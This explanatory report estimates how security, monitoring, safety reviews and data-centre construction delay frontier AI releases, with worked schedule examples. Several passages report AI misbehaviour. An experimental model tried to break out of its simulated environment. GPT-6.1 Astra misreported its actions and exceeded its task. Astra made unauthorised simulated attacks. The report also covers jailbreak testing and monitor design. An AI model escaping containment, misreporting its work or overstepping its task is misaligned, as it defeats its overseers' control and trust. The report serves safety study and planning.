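If 60% of the run's computing generates attempts, OpenAI monitors all of them, and monitoring an attempt takes 20% as much computing as generating it, the run needs 0.6 × 0.2, or 12%, more computing. On the same cluster, a 30-day RL stage would take 33.6 days. To keep the original date, OpenAI would need 112,000 accelerators instead of 100,000. If it can't change the date or add accelerators, it has to cut the training by about 11%.

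| Share of computing that generates attempts | Share of attempts monitored | Extra computing | Added to a 30-day RL stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | All | 8% | 2.4 days |
| 60% | Half | 6% | 1.8 days |
| 60% | All | 12% | 3.6 days |
| 80% | All | 16% | 4.8 days |

OpenAI requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. Since 7 August, it has also required monitoring for all other uses of Astra with tools. Pretraining involves no attempts and no tools, so this kind of monitoring should add almost nothing to the example's 88 days.

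The extra computing required varies substantially between kinds of work, partly because the system has several stages. A simple detector examines the model's internal activity at every token and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more computing. Suppose the detector adds 5% to the computing used by every attempt, and a full investigation uses three times as much computing as the attempt but is needed for only 5% of them. The total increase is 20%. If twice as many attempts need an investigation, the increase is 35%, and the run in the main example needs 21% more computing instead of 12%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a detector with many false alarms can add a lot of computing.

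False alarms can also stop training. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If such pauses stopped an RL run for three hours twice a week, they would add about a day to a 30-day stage.

Some systems check an action before a tool carries it out. Anthropic built a detector for its security tests that can block actions at this point, and it adapted a similar detector for training. The 100,000-token attempt in an earlier example takes about 17 minutes. If it involves 200 actions and each check takes half a second, the checks add 100 seconds. The accelerators can work on other attempts during the checks, so the delay matters mainly when the next update has to wait for the slowest attempts.

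OpenAI doesn't intend to charge customers for the monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI must therefore pay for the extra computing itself, and while accelerators are scarce, it may have to take some from research to run the monitoring.

### What stronger protection of the weights costs

The American research institute RAND has proposed five security levels for model weights, each defined by the attackers it can stop. The first protects against amateurs, and the fifth would withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. The time needed to reach a level depends on the developer's existing systems and on how many employees and programs use the weights, so the same level could delay two developers by very different amounts.

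Evidence from the companies is more useful for estimating a delay, though it is incomplete. In early April 2026, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to improve its security, partly because Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Anthropic reduced the number of people and programs with permanent access to systems that hold model weights, and its clusters now block outgoing traffic by default. It reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers temporarily left pretraining and reinforcement learning. Its product teams paused work on most new features.

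Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its normal work, and most had done so by early summer. If the 150 engineers spent ten weeks on this, it took about 29 years of engineering time. Most of that probably delayed products more than training. Moving researchers off their usual work affected training more directly, but Anthropic has not said how many moved or how far their work fell behind.

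The six-week postponement of pretraining is the clearest published delay connected with protecting model weights. It also gives Anthropic time for alignment and monitoring work, so only part of the delay can be attributed to weight security. Six weeks would lengthen the 88-day example by about half if no other work could proceed in the meantime.

The lasting effect on research speed is harder to measure. A researcher without permanent access has to request it for each experiment, and someone has to supply software and data to a program that cannot reach the internet. A researcher who runs four experiments a week and waits two hours for each approval spends a fifth of a 40-hour week waiting. The loss could be close to zero if the researcher has other work to do, but much more of the waiting becomes delay if each experiment depends on the result of the last. Comparing the time from proposing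 an experiment to getting its result, before and after the new controls, would show the effect better than counting security measures. Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts of their new controls contain no such measurements.

### Whether early security work saves time

The case for doing security work early is that a developer can do it alongside other preparations, whereas an incident interrupts a run already in progress. OpenAI's experience supports this. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards it already used for its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but it had not applied them to that research work. Applying them sooner would have used more computing but might have avoided much of the summer's disruption.

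Anthropic has experimental evidence that careful checking reduces the danger. It trained a model on 80 RL environments that allowed cheating, then tested it in simulations based partly on that summer's incidents. The model tried to break out of its simulated environment and attacked simulated systems. The same model before this training and several publicly available models did not misbehave as much. Anthropic suspects that its checks prevented more serious incidents. The experiment makes this plausible, but it does not show how many days of interruption the checks avoided.

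Early security work did not prevent every stop. In August, after OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said that it did not need to slow down, The Next Web reported. Two weeks later, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company had slowed some of its model development and testing after the incidents. Anthropic acknowledged that its spring security effort had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations. OpenAI had spent weeks strengthening its defences before the September incident. Its automatic shutdown still did not work, and staff took two and a half hours to stop the test after receiving the alert, according to NDTV Profit.

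The opposing view is that security work makes a developer lose its lead over competitors. Amodei himself called the effects of Anthropic's measures "costly delays", and UNN points to pressure from investors to release models quickly. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, intended to continue alone for now while supporting common standards. Because OpenAI and Anthropic both lost some training time in the summer of 2026, each probably lost less ground to the other than the length of its own pause suggests. Both companies want industry-wide coordination, which would further reduce the disadvantage of pausing.

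The two views can be compared in days. Early work saves time if:

**reduction in the chance of a stop × length of the stop > delay caused by the early work**

OpenAI's largest RL run lost between 10 and 38 days in the summer. If the September pause also stopped it, it lost another 6 to 11 days, for a total of 16 to 49. Even if a six-week (42-day) delay like Anthropic's had prevented both stops, the run would have finished at most a week earlier and might have finished nearly four weeks later. These figures make it difficult to justify postponing a run for six weeks only to save time.

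But the calculation includes only delays to training. It leaves out the lead a developer could immediately lose if a competitor stole the weights, and the harm an escaped model could do to other companies. Security work also doesn't have to delay the run. In the earlier case where chips waited 11 to 17 months for electricity, engineers could have spent six weeks securing the training environment without delaying the start.

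## Reviews before new methods and models are used

Even in a secure environment, a developer has to decide whether to use a new training method in a large run and, months later, whether to release the finished model. If reviewers reject the method, the run (or at least its reinforcement learning stage) cannot start, whereas rejecting the model delays only its release.

### Approving a training method

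One way to justify using a method is to write a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power were the first to use safety cases. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) applies the term to training as well as deployment.

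A safety case breaks one large claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. For an RL run, the large claim might be that the model will do no serious harm outside the cluster during training. That could depend on three smaller claims: the training doesn't reward harmful behaviour, the model could not get out if it tried, and staff would notice an attempt in time to stop it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that the system poses no unacceptable risk, so someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

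OpenAI published its proposal on 28 September 2026, during its second pause in training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Full safety cases remain an aspiration. OpenAI doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation, because each new level of capability brings complex behaviour that nobody has seen before. The guidelines leave out the use of a finished model, inside or outside the company, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. They ask for evidence of three sorts:

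| Part of the case | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Alignment (whether the model acts as intended) | Reviews of the training data and graders; penalties for cheating; checks on whether the model can tell when it is being tested |
| Containment | Attacks on the sandbox (the isolated training environment) using checkpoints from the run; similar attacks on every service the model could reach |
| Monitoring | A live detector that misses few harmful actions; an automatic stop if nobody answers a serious alert in time; logs that nobody can alter |

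The developer cannot collect all of this before the run, because the attacks on the sandbox use checkpoints from the run itself. The developer therefore needs to update the case during training.

Several senior leaders would review the case, and each could veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* lists a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. If three reviewers each accept 80% of first drafts and decide independently, 51% of drafts pass without changes. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff, so that one layer of management doesn't hold all of them.

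Writing the case also takes time. Anthropic has estimated that a complete one could easily run to hundreds of pages. A developer that keeps its case up to date throughout development, as UK AISI suggests, can reuse much of it for the next run with the same method.

Reviewers of a new method have no earlier runs to learn from, and the existing tests may target the wrong failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on a single task for a long time. When employees began using it, it failed in ways that OpenAI's tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access and restored limited access only after it had built new tests from those failures, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions.

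Rare failures also take many attempts to rule out. Suppose reviewers want 95% confidence that the model seriously breaks the rules in fewer than one in 10,000 attempts. Testers would need about 30,000 attempts without a violation, since 0.9999^30,000 is about 0.05. A familiar method may already have produced that many in earlier runs. If a new method is for tasks that last three days, and testers can run 5,000 attempts at once, they would need six batches, or 18 days. One violation would usually mean changing the method and starting the count again. Even 30,000 attempts without a violation are weak evidence if the model behaves better when it recognises a test.

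Much of this work can overlap with pretraining, because testers can try a new reinforcement learning method on an older model. If the trials take 40 days and begin by day 48 of the example's 88-day pretraining run, they cause no delay. If they begin on day 60, reinforcement learning starts 12 days late. The developer must still check the method on the new model, which may respond differently.

### The steps before release

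METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that companies' policies typically schedule evaluations during training, before deployment and after it. The tests before deployment take the least time if the developer has done as much as possible during training:

| Step | Possible during training | Must wait for the final model |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Early tests on checkpoints | Repeating the tests, because later training can add abilities |
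| Safeguard tests | Building filters and trying them on an older model | Attacking the exact combination of model and filters that customers will use |
| Outside evaluators | Examining training data, checkpoints and monitoring | Confirming the conclusions |
| Government testing | Tests on checkpoints, if the developer shares them | Testing the release version |
| Approval | Reviewing a draft of the safety case | The decision |
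| Staged access | Limited use by employees | Access for outside users |

**Capability tests** largely determine how much work the later steps require. If tests show that a model cannot do something dangerous, those results may be enough. UK AISI expects more capable models to need other arguments and evidence. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before deployment for models that reach "High" capability, and also during development for those that reach "Critical".

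A model is Critical for hacking if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop working attacks without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks on such targets when given only a general goal. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks, but its training data might have included some of those flaws, so OpenAI built another test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Experts also tested Astra against a protected browser and operating system, and it found new flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. A surprising score can lengthen a review because testers have to build a better test.

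**Safeguard tests** measure how well the model and its filters resist misuse. Testers called red teams try to get around the safeguards with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make the model ignore its rules. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak attempts that asked for prohibited hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 8.5% still had to get past separate filters. OpenAI also repeated jailbreaks from earlier rounds to check that none worked again. Testers have to repeat these jailbreaks on the final version, because any later training could reopen an old weakness.

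Alignment tests measure what a model does without a malicious user. OpenAI gave Astra very hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Astra never tried to cheat, while Sol tried in 56% of tests. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on simulated software suppliers. Both results can be right because the tests gave the model different opportunities, which is a good reason to have more than one organisation do the testing.

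**Outside evaluators** can take months. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo's team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months. The team will examine, among other things, whether training encouraged models to undermine their developers and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. Four months is longer than the whole pretraining run in the example, so such an assessment would badly delay a release if it started only after the model was finished. Apollo can start earlier because it receives training checkpoints.

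Limited access can make such assessments less useful. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes safety researcher Sydney Von Arx, who says that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees and that none can read internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there is no standard for such assessments yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Waiting for permission to interview someone could also lengthen an assessment.

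**Government testing** is voluntary in the United States, and nobody has published how long it takes. In June, after a dispute over its Fable 5 model, Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its frontier models before release (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Brockman said that OpenAI had gone through the standard tests with the government for Astra, and that the government had asked for no changes.

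**Approval and staged access** come last. In staged access, the developer first gives the model to a small group, such as internal testers (Fortune, 2025), and studies the results before admitting more people. A model can therefore have several release dates. OpenAI opened Astra's advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers and planned to admit other security professionals later. Other customers got the model with these functions restricted. A company that needs Astra to look for flaws in its own software may thus wait much longer than one that wants help with spreadsheets.

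### What delayed five releases

| Model | Delay | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About seven months from the end of training to launch | Planned work; no single finding known |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27 days from the first public warning to the start of the rollout | A finding that triggered fixed requirements |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | October release cancelled, with no new date | A finding |
| Claude Fable 5 | 19 days offline, starting three days after launch | A finding after release, followed by a government order |
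| Muse (Meta) | Length unknown | Safety and security concerns; unclear whether a finding or a fixed procedure |

OpenAI spent part of the seven months between training GPT-4 and releasing it on ChatGPT, so it spent at most seven months on safety.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra, and it began the rollout on 3 September. Its framework required stronger safeguards but no fixed waiting period, so the delay depended on how quickly OpenAI could build and test the safeguards. OpenAI had announced no earlier release date, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* described the original timing as unclear, so the 27 days between the announcement and the rollout are not a measurement of the delay.

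OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did worse than Astra on alignment tests. It did not always tell users truthfully what it had done, and it sometimes went beyond its task without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model had also become less "lazy" on difficult tasks, and Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits. Mint reports that a different model was involved in September's training incident. OpenAI hopes to reuse the base model for further reinforcement learning, thezvi reports. In the running example, a similar decision would add another 30-day RL stage and new tests, but not another 88 days of pretraining.

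The government reviewed Fable 5 before its release, but problems still arose afterwards. The Commerce Department and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation had reportedly tested the model, and Anthropic was "not told not to deploy" it, according to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*. Anthropic released it on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon then got the model to disclose flaws in some software code, and Amazon's chief executive mentioned this to officials.

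On 12 June the government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The Amazon finding started these events, though an independent security expert thought it minor, and Transformer could not tell whether security or hostility towards Anthropic had motivated the order. The government's reaction to the finding determined how long Fable 5 stayed offline. GovCon Wire reports that Anthropic added updated filters before restoring access on 1 July.

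Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September that Meta had delayed Muse over safety and security concerns. That is too little information to tell whether the delay came from a failed test or from a review that took longer than planned.

A developer can include both causes in an estimate:

**average release delay = planned review + chance of a serious finding × (repair + repeated tests)**

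Suppose the final tests take 21 days, one model in four fails them, and a failure means repeating the 30-day RL stage and the tests. If the repaired model passes, the average delay is 21 + 0.25 × 51, or about 34 days, but three in four releases would take 21 days and one in four would take 72. The one-in-four failure rate is an assumption, because companies disclose far more about the releases they stop than about the reviews that models pass.

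### What the law requires

As of early December 2026, no American or European law imposes a fixed waiting period that would delay the example model. The laws mostly require documents and assessments.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The example run passes that level after about 15 days. The developer must publish a report on a new frontier model before or when it releases the model. It doesn't need the state's approval, so it can write the report during the final tests and release the model the day those tests end.

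The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, which the example passes in a day and a half. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, but can continue training in the meantime. It must also test the model and reduce serious risks. OpenAI (2026) has published a framework that explains how its practices fit both laws. The framework applies to models released outside the company and, in some cases, to internal use where a model might evade oversight.

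Six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord in September 2026. Its terms include internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. According to thezvi, OpenAI says its outside assessments fulfill its commitments under the accord. In August the Trump administration briefed companies on a separate framework for testing models before release, but the companies still didn't know how long a review would take or who would do it.

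The greatest legal uncertainty is what the government might do without a fixed procedure. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the June order an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models. The Commerce Secretary later described two weeks of work to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, although no law had required approval before its launch. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* concluded that the government had no set process for approving frontier models. A planner can therefore enter zero for a legal waiting period but should allow for a possible extra delay from government intervention.

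Legislation may change this, as Representative Josh Gottheimer was preparing a bill in June to make testing mandatory. OpenAI has since proposed that developers prove they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass an agreed level of capability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The proposal would measure capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that different labs' scores are hard to compare and don't capture some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal does not specify how it would be enforced, and it ties the review to capability instead of a number of days.

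### Whether competition shortens reviews

When one developer tests for an extra month, only that developer is delayed, and a competitor can use the month to win customers. Anthropic used a version of this argument in February 2026, when it changed its safety policy and withdrew a commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. In the new policy, Anthropic warns that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe". The argument has some merit, but it gives every developer a reason to continue as long as any competitor is less careful.

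Release dates are consistent with shorter reviews. OpenAI launched GPT-4 about seven months after training it, but planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra less than two months after it began rolling out Astra. Unless testing of 6.1 began before Astra's launch, 6.1 would have had less than a third of the time GPT-4 had. This comparison can't show that competition was the reason for the shorter gap, because automated red teams work faster than people, an update may need fewer new tests than a new generation, and GPT-4's seven months included other work.

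The number of days that testers had with each final model would be better evidence, but developers seldom publish it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, expects how long safety efforts last to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment. At the time, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public.

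Developers have still stopped releases after serious findings. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra even though, in thezvi's view, Anthropic already had the stronger model in Opus 5.5. OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's development and ended its employees' access to the long-running model. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues that developers need "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, not a fixed delay. By that measure, a short review can be enough if the tests are ready and the model passes them.

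The two positions concern different parts of the delay. Competition gives a developer a strong reason to cut planned testing that might find nothing, but a much weaker reason to release a model that it already knows will deceive customers. Shorter testing, however, is less likely to find serious problems. If a particular failure appears at random times, on average once in 40 days of testing, a 60-day review has a 78% chance of finding it and a 20-day review has a 39% chance. The cancelled releases show that OpenAI acts on some of the problems it finds, but they don't show how many it would have found with more time.

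Shared rules could reduce the pressure. OpenAI says it lost ground because of its autumn pause and didn't know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027. thezvi has suggested that, in the meantime, Anthropic use its lead to hold back its next large model until a competitor catches up. He did not ask for a public commitment, because an agreement between competitors to delay products could break antitrust law.

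## Combining the delays into one date

Many delays overlap, so adding up every possible delay would give a release date that is much too late. Adding up the average lengths of the stages on the longest path usually gives a date that is too early. A diagram of the stages helps a planner avoid both mistakes.

A forecaster can draw a box for each stage, with an arrow to every stage that can't start without it. Stages with no chain of arrows between them can run side by side. Each stage gets a low, a middle and a high duration, and a probability for each. The forecaster then works through the diagram from the chip order to the release, starting each stage when the last of the stages it depends on has finished. With the middle durations, this gives a provisional date and the critical path.

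The critical path can change when a stage runs late, so the planner also has to try other combinations of durations. With only a few stages, the planner can calculate every combination. With many, the planner can run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random duration for each stage, works out the release date and repeats this thousands of times. The share of results that fall by a given date is the estimated chance of meeting it.

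### Why side-by-side stages finish later than their averages

Suppose the chips and the building are each equally likely to be on time or four months late. Each is two months late on average. Training needs both, so it starts on time only if neither is late. If the delays are independent, that happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise, training starts four months late, so the average delay is three months. If the chips and the building are always late together, training starts on time half the time and the average delay is two months.

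The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, calls this effect merge bias. In an example from GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, two tests each have a 60% chance of finishing on time, so a milestone that needs both has a 36% chance. A third such test lowers the chance to 22%. GAO also describes a Coast Guard ship whose delivery milestone depended on 57 converging activities. Even if each independently had a 99% chance of finishing on time, there would be only a 56% chance that all 57 did.

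PERT, a planning method from the 1950s, also uses three estimates for each stage, but its original form adds up the averages along a single path. The Project Management Institute's *Project schedule risk analysis* advises against using PERT to measure risk in any schedule with parallel paths, and GAO recommends simulation.

### The example from chip order to release

Suppose the developer orders 100,000 accelerators and its generating equipment on 1 January 2027, and begins clearing land for the data centre the same day. It already has its permits and fuel supply. Each stage has a 25% chance of taking its low duration, a 50% chance of taking its middle one and a 25% chance of taking its high one. These probabilities are judgements, and the calculation treats the stages as independent.

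| Stage | Low | Middle | High | Effect on release of going from low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, from order to delivery | 8 months | 12 months | 20 months | 62 days |
| Site, from land clearing to power and cooling | 13 months | 18 months | 24 months | 335 days |
| Installation | 30 days | 60 days | 150 days | 120 days |
| Pretraining, with hardware failures | 98 days | 117 days | 155 days | 57 days |
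| Reinforcement learning, with monitoring and pauses | 30 days | 34 days | 48 days | 18 days |
| Release review | 21 days | 21 days | 72 days | 51 days |

The chip and site stages run at the same time, and the other stages follow one after another. The last column shows the effect of changing one stage's duration at a time while the others stay at their middle durations.

Most of the durations come from evidence in earlier sections. The chips take seven months to make. The developer also waits one month if its supplier has a tenth of TSMC's packaging capacity, five months if it has a fiftieth, and 13 months if production has to wait for a new substrate line. The low figure for the site is the time from land clearing to the first racks at Abilene, and the other two are the delivery times for engines and fuel cells. The longest installation time is based on the problems with early GB200 racks.

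The high figure for pretraining combines ten-minute restarts with the slow return to full speed that Reflection experienced. The high figure for reinforcement learning includes a two-week pause. The release review takes 72 days if the model fails and has to repeat its reinforcement learning. Six weeks of security work and 40 days of trials for a new training method take place during the wait for the site, so they add no delay.

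Calculating all 729 combinations gives these results:

| Outcome | Days after the order | Release date |
|---|---|---|
| Every stage at its low duration | 575 | July 2028 |
| 10% chance of release by | 662 | October 2028 |
| Every stage at its middle duration | 779 | February 2029 |
| 50% chance of release by | 838 | April 2029 |
| 90% chance of release by | 1,009 | October 2029 |
| Every stage at its high duration | 1,156 | March 2030 |

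A reasonable forecast is therefore April 2029, with an 80% range from October 2028 to October 2029. A developer that used only the middle durations would promise February 2029 and have about a one-in-three chance of meeting that date.

The average release comes 843 days after the order, 64 days later than the plan based on middle durations. About 43 of those days come from the fact that most stages can run over by more than they can finish early. Merge bias adds the other 21. The site takes longer than the chips on average, but late chips hold up the start in about one case in five.

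The site affects the release date far more than any other stage. A developer that already had a site with power and cooling would release the model about six months earlier on average, and the chip order would then be the largest source of uncertainty. Using a single row for the site also hides some risk, because power, cooling and construction are separate jobs that must all finish. GAO's *Conducting a Schedule Risk Analysis* warns that a condensed schedule can hide merging paths like these. A developer planning a real site should give each job its own row.

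### Delays that count less, or more, than they seem to

With middle durations, the chips have six months of slack, so adding a four-month chip delay to the release date would make the forecast four months too late.

It is also easy to overestimate the delay a pause causes. In the earlier case of suspended reinforcement learning tasks, a 28-day review delayed the model by only four days because the cluster had other work to do on the same model. Work on a different model would make the pause less expensive but would not reduce the delay to the paused model.

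Shared causes can make a forecast much too confident. A fault in a new generation of accelerators could hold up deliveries, force changes to the building, lengthen installation and cause more failures during training. Something like this happened at a data centre that Core Scientific was preparing in Denton, Texas, for the cloud company CoreWeave. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) reports that the reasons given for the delays included changes to the building's infrastructure after Nvidia redesigned the GB200. Permits and weather also caused delays there.

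In the example, the chance that the site and all the later stages take their high durations is one in 1,024 if the stages are independent and one in four if they are perfectly correlated. Perfect correlation would make the average release 21 days earlier, because it would remove merge bias, but it would also make a release in March 2030 a serious possibility. The real stages are probably somewhere between independent and perfectly correlated. A simulation can allow for this by first drawing at random whether the accelerators have a serious fault and, if they do, making long durations more likely in every stage the fault would affect.

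### How late announced dates usually are

Whether a company's announced date is a reasonable middle estimate depends on how often such projects finish on time, and the published figures differ widely. The research company Sightline Climate found that 26% of 110 large data centres due in 2025 ran late, and it expected 30–50% of those due in 2026 to do so, according to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026). Atif Ansar, an Oxford researcher who co-founded the company Foresight Works, says in Fierce Network's *Optimism could kill the data center boom* that nine in ten data centres are late and that the average delay is 34%.

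An announced date had about a 74% chance of holding in 2025 by Sightline's figure, but has a 10% chance by Ansar's. Part of the gap may come from how each counts a delay. Sightline describes late projects as spilling over into the next year, so it may not count a site as delayed if it was due in March and opened in November of the same year.

Other estimates for 2026 are close to Sightline's forecast. Oxford Smith School's *35-50% of planned AI data centres are behind schedule* (2026) describes a white paper that Ansar led, so it is not independent of his other figure. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays* (2026) reports that the analytics company SynMax used satellite images to identify possible delays at about 40% of AI data centre sites. The companies involved denied the delays.

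Knuhtsen and colleagues, who work for SemiAnalysis, think such figures exaggerate the problem because they count speculative projects that never had a realistic chance of opening in 2026. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) supports part of this criticism, reporting that up to 11 gigawatts of the capacity in Sightline's 2026 list showed no sign of construction, although a data centre typically takes 12 to 18 months to build. SemiAnalysis's own forecast of how much capacity the largest cloud companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1% over six months. But SemiAnalysis sells that forecast, and a stable forecast can still be wrong. Still, a planner should check whether a site has equipment on order and walls going up before applying an industry-wide rate.

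Projects that are well under way can also run late. In March 2025, the developer of a New Jersey data centre for the cloud company Nebius planned to deliver the first 50 megawatts in four months. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that it took 10 or 11 months, which they still consider very fast. Late deliveries from suppliers added two months, and installing the electrical and cooling equipment then took far longer than putting up the building's shell.

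A few projects run extremely late. In *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022) studied 5,392 information technology projects and found many small cost overruns and a few enormous ones. The enormous ones were far more common than a bell curve would predict. Schedule overruns in part of the sample followed the same pattern. The researchers propose that a problem in one component spreads to others that depend on it, and they showed in a simulation that this could produce such a pattern. An AI cluster also has many parts that depend on one another, though the projects studied were not data centres.

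Oracle's Jupiter site in New Mexico may be one of these extreme cases. In June 2026 Oracle expected to deliver it in the first half of 2027, while SemiAnalysis expected first power in 2029 because of the missing gas pipeline. The example's high figure for the site, 24 months, does not cover a delay of this size. Raising it to 36 months would make the average release date three months later but leave the median at April 2029. A developer that reports only the median would therefore give no warning of such a delay.

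### Announced and actual dates at Abilene

For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, we can directly compare the announced schedule with estimates of when each building could run its chips. Crusoe (2025), the company building the site, announced in March 2025 that the first two buildings would have power in the first half of the year and that it would complete six more in mid-2026. The estimates in the last column come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, which uses satellite images, permits and company statements.

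| Buildings | Announced in March 2025 | Operational |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Power in the first half of 2025 | About 26 September 2025 |
| 2 | Power in the first half of 2025 | About 24 December 2025 |
| 3 and 4 | Completion in mid-2026 | About 23 May 2026 |
| 5 and 6 | Completion in mid-2026 | By 10 September 2026 |
| 7 and 8 | Completion in mid-2026 | About 1 November 2026, unconfirmed |

Buildings 3 and 4 appear to have been early, but their building permits gave a date of March 2026, and Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that they were still not online in June. WTOP News' *Microsoft takes over a Texas AI data center expansion* (2026) reports that by March 2026 the expected completion date for the last six buildings had moved to the end of the year.

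If Epoch AI's estimate for the last two buildings is right, the second phase took about 593 days from the announcement instead of 469, or 26% longer, which is close to Ansar's average. But Crusoe may have come much closer to its own targets than this suggests, because a building can have power, or be complete, well before its chips are ready. Oracle began delivering racks in June 2025, within the period Crusoe had given for power. At another Stargate site in Texas, Epoch AI allows six months between the end of construction and full operation. A forecast that uses an announced completion date without adding installation time will be months too early, even if the builder finishes on time.

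The first two buildings together hold slightly more computing power than the example needs. They were ready nearly 19 months after land clearing began, compared with 20 months for the site and installation in the example's middle case. The comparison is encouraging, but the example's low figure for the site also came from Abilene, and Cleanview had not measured faster construction anywhere. Cleanview also cites reports that problems with power and cooling equipment took the operational site offline for days at a time during its first winter.

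Forecasts should change as evidence arrives. In April 2026, a post by Oracle implied that only 200 megawatts were running at Abilene. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that it then moved its estimated dates for buildings 3 and 4 from April to late May. After a review, it also moved the dates for buildings 7 and 8 from July to November. In the example, the 80% range for the release spans 347 days when the developer places its order. Once the accelerators have reached a finished site, the range for the remaining time spans 152 days, from 202 to 354.

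## How far delays in compute slow AI progress

A delay to one model doesn't necessarily slow the whole field. If one developer finishes three months late, a competitor may release a similar model first. A shortage that affects every developer matters more, especially if it permanently slows the growth of computing power. Suppose the leading developers' computing power grows fourfold a year. If they all lose three months once, they remain three months behind. If growth falls to twofold a year, they need two years to reach the level they expected in one, and ten years to reach the level they expected in five.

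Forecasters disagree about how much this growth will slow and about how much of AI progress depends on it.

### Why growth in computing may slow

In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argued that growth would soon slow because larger computing projects take longer to complete. They estimated how long a developer has to wait at each level of investment:

| What the investment requires | Amount invested | Lead time |
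|---|---|---|
| Renting accelerators | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying accelerators | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Substantially upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | About 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

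The developer's $300 billion of chip orders exceed what existing factories can make, so the developer has to wait for a manufacturer to build another factory.

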